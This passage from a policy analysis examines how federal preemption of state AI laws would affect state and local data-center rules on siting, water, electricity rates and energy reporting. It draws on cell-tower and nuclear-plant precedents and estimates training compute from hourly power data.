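Reporting duties have met more resistance. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed California's AB 93, which would have made data centers report their water use to their water suppliers. He said he was reluctant to impose "rigid reporting requirements" on the industry without knowing their full effect. Other states are still interested. Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers* lists mandatory water-use reporting among the main trends in state data-center regulation, where legislators introduced more than 200 bills in 2025.

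Companies can challenge these rules without any federal AI law. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*, developers have accused local officials of exceeding their authority and violating due process and equal protection. Mondaq also expects claims under the Federal Power Act, which gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) control over interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales and leaves most retail sales to the states. An exception in an AI law would establish only that the AI law does not preempt the state rule, and would not defeat claims under the Federal Power Act unless it mentioned that statute. Texas's SB 6 is less vulnerable to those claims than most state electricity rules because the main Texas grid is largely outside FERC's control.

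### What the executive order would have spared

In section 8 of his December 2025 order, as published in the Federal Register, President Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state AI laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms."

The word "infrastructure" probably goes with both nouns, including "AI compute", which would limit the exception to physical things such as chips and buildings. A state duty to report the size of a computing cluster would fit that reading, but a duty to report how many operations a training run used would not fit it well.

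The end of the sentence makes an exception, but its scope is unclear. Read literally, it lets the advisers propose preempting *state* permitting reforms that apply to every kind of project. That makes little sense, since such reforms usually help builders. The White House probably meant *federal* reforms. In that case, the advisers could not propose a law aimed at state data-center rules, but they could propose one that speeds up permits for all large construction projects, even if it overrides those rules.

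Congress could, for example, give states 90 days to decide on any large industrial project and treat the application as approved if they missed the deadline. Under such a law, New York could not have held up data centers while it finished a study. Congress could also shorten environmental reviews or limit the time for suing over them, and none of these laws would need to mention data centers.

The order does not explain how general a reform must be. A federal law on permits for "any facility that uses 50 megawatts or more" would be general in form, but it would mostly help data centers in a state where they make up most of the large projects waiting for power. If such a law counted as generally applicable, the advisers could have proposed overriding nearly all the siting rules that the exception seemed to protect. To prevent this, a drafter could preserve state rules "including when they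 apply to a data center as one of several kinds of facility."

### How the bills in Congress compare

The 2025 moratorium favored states that wanted more data centers. Center for American Progress Action quotes the moratorium's exception for laws that "streamline licensing, permitting, routing, zoning" and similar procedures to help AI spread. That exception would have protected city rules that made data centers easier to build. A city that restricted them would have had to argue that a rule about buildings does not regulate AI systems, even though the bill defined those systems to include hardware.

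The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act needed no exception for most state siting, energy and tax rules for data centers, because choosing a building site or buying electricity falls outside Obernolte and Trahan's definition of "development." A dispute could still arise under the functional test that Bullock expects courts to use. For example, if a state barred data centers from running a single computing job at full power for more than 30 days, a developer could reasonably argue that the state was regulating training.

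H.R. 9925 also omits data centers from its list of protected state laws, but it preempts only three subjects: audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. Most data-center rules, such as water limits, fall outside those subjects. A landlord that only rents out space for other companies' servers could not invoke section 9 in any case, because the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives protects only AI developers.

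Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill in August that would explicitly protect siting rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026) would bar the head of any federal agency from overriding state or local "land-use, zoning, siting, or permitting authority" over data centers on land the federal government does not own. Agencies also could not require a locality to give up that authority as a condition of federal funding for a data center. FastDemocracy's *HR 10119* (2026) lists the bill as in committee.

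Barrett's bill would restrain only agency heads, so it would do less than its title suggests. If Congress passed a separate law preempting local data-center rules, a developer could sue a city under that law without any agency taking part. The bill also does not cover electricity rates, water, taxes or reporting. An earlier bill, H.R. 9262, would protect local zoning decisions too, and would require developers to sign community benefit agreements to get federal tax incentives, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9262 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026).

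Preemption can also come from members of Congress who want stricter treatment of data centers. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, introduced H.R. 8033 in March. According to a summary by congress.wiki (2026), the bill would give FERC exclusive authority over the retail rates that covered utilities charge large data centers, and would make the data centers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. State regulators would lose a power they have held for decades, even if they had used it to protect households from higher bills.

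The Ratepayer Protection Act pursues a similar goal without displacing the states. The Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Congressman Gabe Evans Introduces Bipartisan Bill* (2026) describes it as proposing standards for state utility commissions to use when they connect large customers. The National Association of Counties' *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act* reports House passage in its headline. An amendment to H.R. 9340 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses a 1978 utility law for the same purpose, covering computing sites of 100 megawatts or more. Under that law, state regulators must consider a federal standard but may reject it. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), so Congress can use it to influence state rules without preempting them.

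### Cell towers: local control, with one forbidden reason

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 leaves decisions about where to put cell towers to state and local governments, but they may not reject a tower "on the basis of the environmental effects of radio frequency emissions" if it meets the FCC's emission limits. They may still reject a tower because of how it looks or because it is too close to a road.

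The Act also requires a city to decide within a reasonable time, put any refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. The city may not adopt rules that effectively prohibit wireless service. A company has 30 days to challenge a refusal in court.

A law that bars officials from acting for one reason does little if they can present that reason as a different one. For example, residents who fear radiation may tell the city council that a cell tower will lower the value of their homes. In *AT&T Wireless Services v. City of Carlsbad* (2003), a federal district court in California held that a city could not rely on such testimony when the expected loss came from fear of emissions. The court could make that ruling because it had a written record of what residents had said.

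For AI, Congress could write, "A State or locality may not refuse or restrict a data center because of catastrophic risk from AI models, if their developers comply with this Act." A county could still refuse a data center because the local river was running low, but not because it expected someone to train a dangerous model there.

### Nuclear plants: the same ban, for a different reason

The Atomic Energy Act leaves nuclear safety to the federal government but preserves state regulation "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards." In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Pacific Gas & Electric and another utility argued that the ban was really a safety law.

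In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new nuclear plants. California had argued that without a disposal method, waste could pile up, force plants to shut down and make their electricity unpredictably expensive. The Court accepted this economic reason but said federal law would preempt a ban based on safety. It declined to look for the legislators' true motive because different members might have voted for different reasons, and because California could have stopped the plants anyway by refusing each one on economic grounds.

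*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) made it even harder to challenge a state's motives. Virginia had banned uranium mining, which the Atomic Energy Act does not regulate on private land. A mining company argued that the state was really worried about radiation from processing the ore, which the Act does regulate. The Court upheld the ban 6–3. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three of the six, warned judges against searching for hidden purposes. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the other three, agreed with the result but thought his discussion of motive went further than the case required. The dissenters would have let the company argue that Virginia was using its power over mining to regulate processing.

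An exception based on purpose would therefore protect most states that can give a believable local reason. New York would easily qualify because its study covers electricity, water, air and noise. A state that banned data centers "to slow the development of dangerous AI" would not qualify, but its lawyers would know to give a local reason instead.

### Hourly power data as a measure of compute

Suppose a state requires every data center above 50 megawatts to report its electricity use for each hour of the year. Grid planners have good reason to want these figures, because a region needs enough power for its busiest hour as well as for the whole year. But an analyst could also use them to estimate each data center's compute.

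Take a site that draws 100 megawatts and contains only Nvidia H100 chips, which came into wide use in 2023. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of cooling and other equipment. The site could therefore power about 71,000 chips. If training used 40 percent of their peak capacity, the site would perform:

71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 operations per second

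At that rate, a training run would pass 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws and the federal bills, in about 41 days.

The estimate depends on how efficient the chips are and how many of them are used for training, which an electricity report does not show. If the chips were twice as efficient, the run would pass the threshold in about 20 days. If half of them were used to serve customers instead, it would take more than 80 days. Hourly figures, unlike an annual total, help to separate the two uses, because training tends to draw steady power for weeks while customer demand rises and falls with the time of day.

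Now suppose Congress has barred state laws "relating to AI compute" and wants to spare ordinary energy rules. It could define the exception by subject:

"Nothing in this Act preempts a State or local law to the extent that it concerns land use, electricity, water or taxes."

The hourly report would survive preemption because it concerns electricity. But a state could also require a report of the electricity used in each training run. That figure concerns electricity too, yet it would give the state almost the same information as a compute report.

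An exception based on purpose could follow the Atomic Energy Act:

"Nothing in this Act preempts a State or local law adopted for a purpose other than monitoring or controlling the development of AI models."

Whether a reporting requirement is an energy rule or a compute report depends more on the state's reason for collecting the data than on the data itself. A requirement to give a utility commission hourly data to prevent blackouts is an energy rule, but it is a compute report if the statute sends the same data to an AI safety office to find undeclared training runs. A law with both purposes is harder to classify, though under the approach in *Pacific Gas & Electric*, a court would probably accept the grid-planning reason and uphold it.

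Congress could instead list what it wants to protect:

"Nothing in this Act preempts a State or local law on zoning, siting or permits for data centers; electricity rates, grid connection or emergency power cuts; water use or noise; taxes; or reports of the total electricity or water used at a site."

The last item would protect the hourly report from preemption whatever the state's motive, but it would not protect a breakdown by training run. If Congress left that item out, as Barrett's list does, the federal law would probably preempt the report, because "relating to" is broad enough to cover it.

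| What the state requires | Exception by subject | Exception by purpose | Exception by list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly site totals, for grid planning | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The same totals, to find undeclared training runs | Survives | Falls | Survives |
| Electricity used in each training run | Probably survives | Falls unless the state shows an energy reason | Falls |
| Hourly totals plus the number and type of chips | Totals survive; chip details doubtful | Depends on the state's reason | Totals survive; chip details fall |

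A state requirement to report a data center's total electricity use is best treated as an energy rule, even though the total reveals something about compute. Utilities already measure it to bill their largest customers, and it does not show which model a company trained or whether it trained one at all. The requirement becomes a compute reporting rule when the state also asks about the chips, how heavily they were used and for which training run. A list of the state rules exempt from preemption draws that line most clearly, but Congress would have to amend it if states began regulating something new, such as private power plants built beside data centers.

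Whether the hourly electricity totals need an exception also depends on the main preemption clause. If Congress wrote a ceiling on "compute reports" and defined them as reports of operations performed, states could still require the totals without one. H.R. 9925 would preempt them only if a state used them to watch for catastrophic risk. Even then, the state could ask the utility for the data, because the bill protects AI developers, not power companies.

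Developers reasonably worry that competitors could learn from hourly electricity figures when a company had started a large training run, and perhaps when it was about to finish. A state should therefore keep each site's figures confidential and publish only regional totals, but it should be free to share the site figures with the Commerce Department. Commerce would have reason to question a developer that reported a run just below 10^26 operations if its data center had used enough electricity for three times as many.

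Common measurements would make such comparisons easier. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9372, Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act* would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology improve how data centers measure and report energy and water use. States could adopt its measures and keep their own right to the data.

### The industry's reply

AI companies can object that a preemption clause that leaves these rules to states protects the wrong thing. A developer that cannot build or power a data center cannot train a model in it, however few rules the state has about models. New York's moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Long and Webb (2026) report in *'I wouldn't call it panic'* that AI advocates fear New York's pause will encourage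 Democrats elsewhere to add restrictions. Oregon's pause followed within months. Trump demanded that New York reverse course, but Hochul refused, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*.

The industry cannot count on state legislatures for help. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) observes that states have overridden local limits on housing but are unlikely to do so for data centers, which are far less popular. The obvious next step for the industry is to ask Congress for help.

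The reply is right about how siting rules affect a particular project, but that effect stops at the state line. A company that is refused a data center in New York can build in Texas and sell the resulting model in New York, whereas a New York rule on how the company trains the model would still apply to training in Texas. The case for one national rule is therefore much weaker for siting than for training. The case for a national siting rule would become stronger if most states with spare electricity adopted pauses at once, but cities such as Umatilla have strong financial reasons to resist them.

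Local residents also face higher power bills, noise and pressure on water supplies, which a national rule would tend to neglect. This is one reason NACo wants Congress to preserve county authority over siting and zoning. A federal reporting law is no substitute for that authority, since reporting a training run to Commerce does not reduce any of these problems.

The industry has a better argument against letting states use permits to bring back rules that Congress has preempted. A state might approve a data center only if every developer that trains there publishes a safety framework or admits state auditors. It could defend this as a zoning condition under an exception for "land use." Congress can prevent this with the cell-tower approach, by adding that a state may not make a permit depend on duties that the federal law has preempted. A court could then strike the condition and leave the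 rest of the state's zoning law in place.

Congress should be more careful with the cell-tower law's ban on rules that effectively prohibit service. One city's refusal can leave people without a signal because a phone company needs towers near its customers. A county that refuses a training center seldom denies anyone service, since the center can serve customers hundreds of miles away. But the law's duty to decide within a reasonable time is worth copying. If Congress gave states a year to rule on each application, New York could complete its study and still refuse a project, but it could not leave the developer waiting indefinitely.
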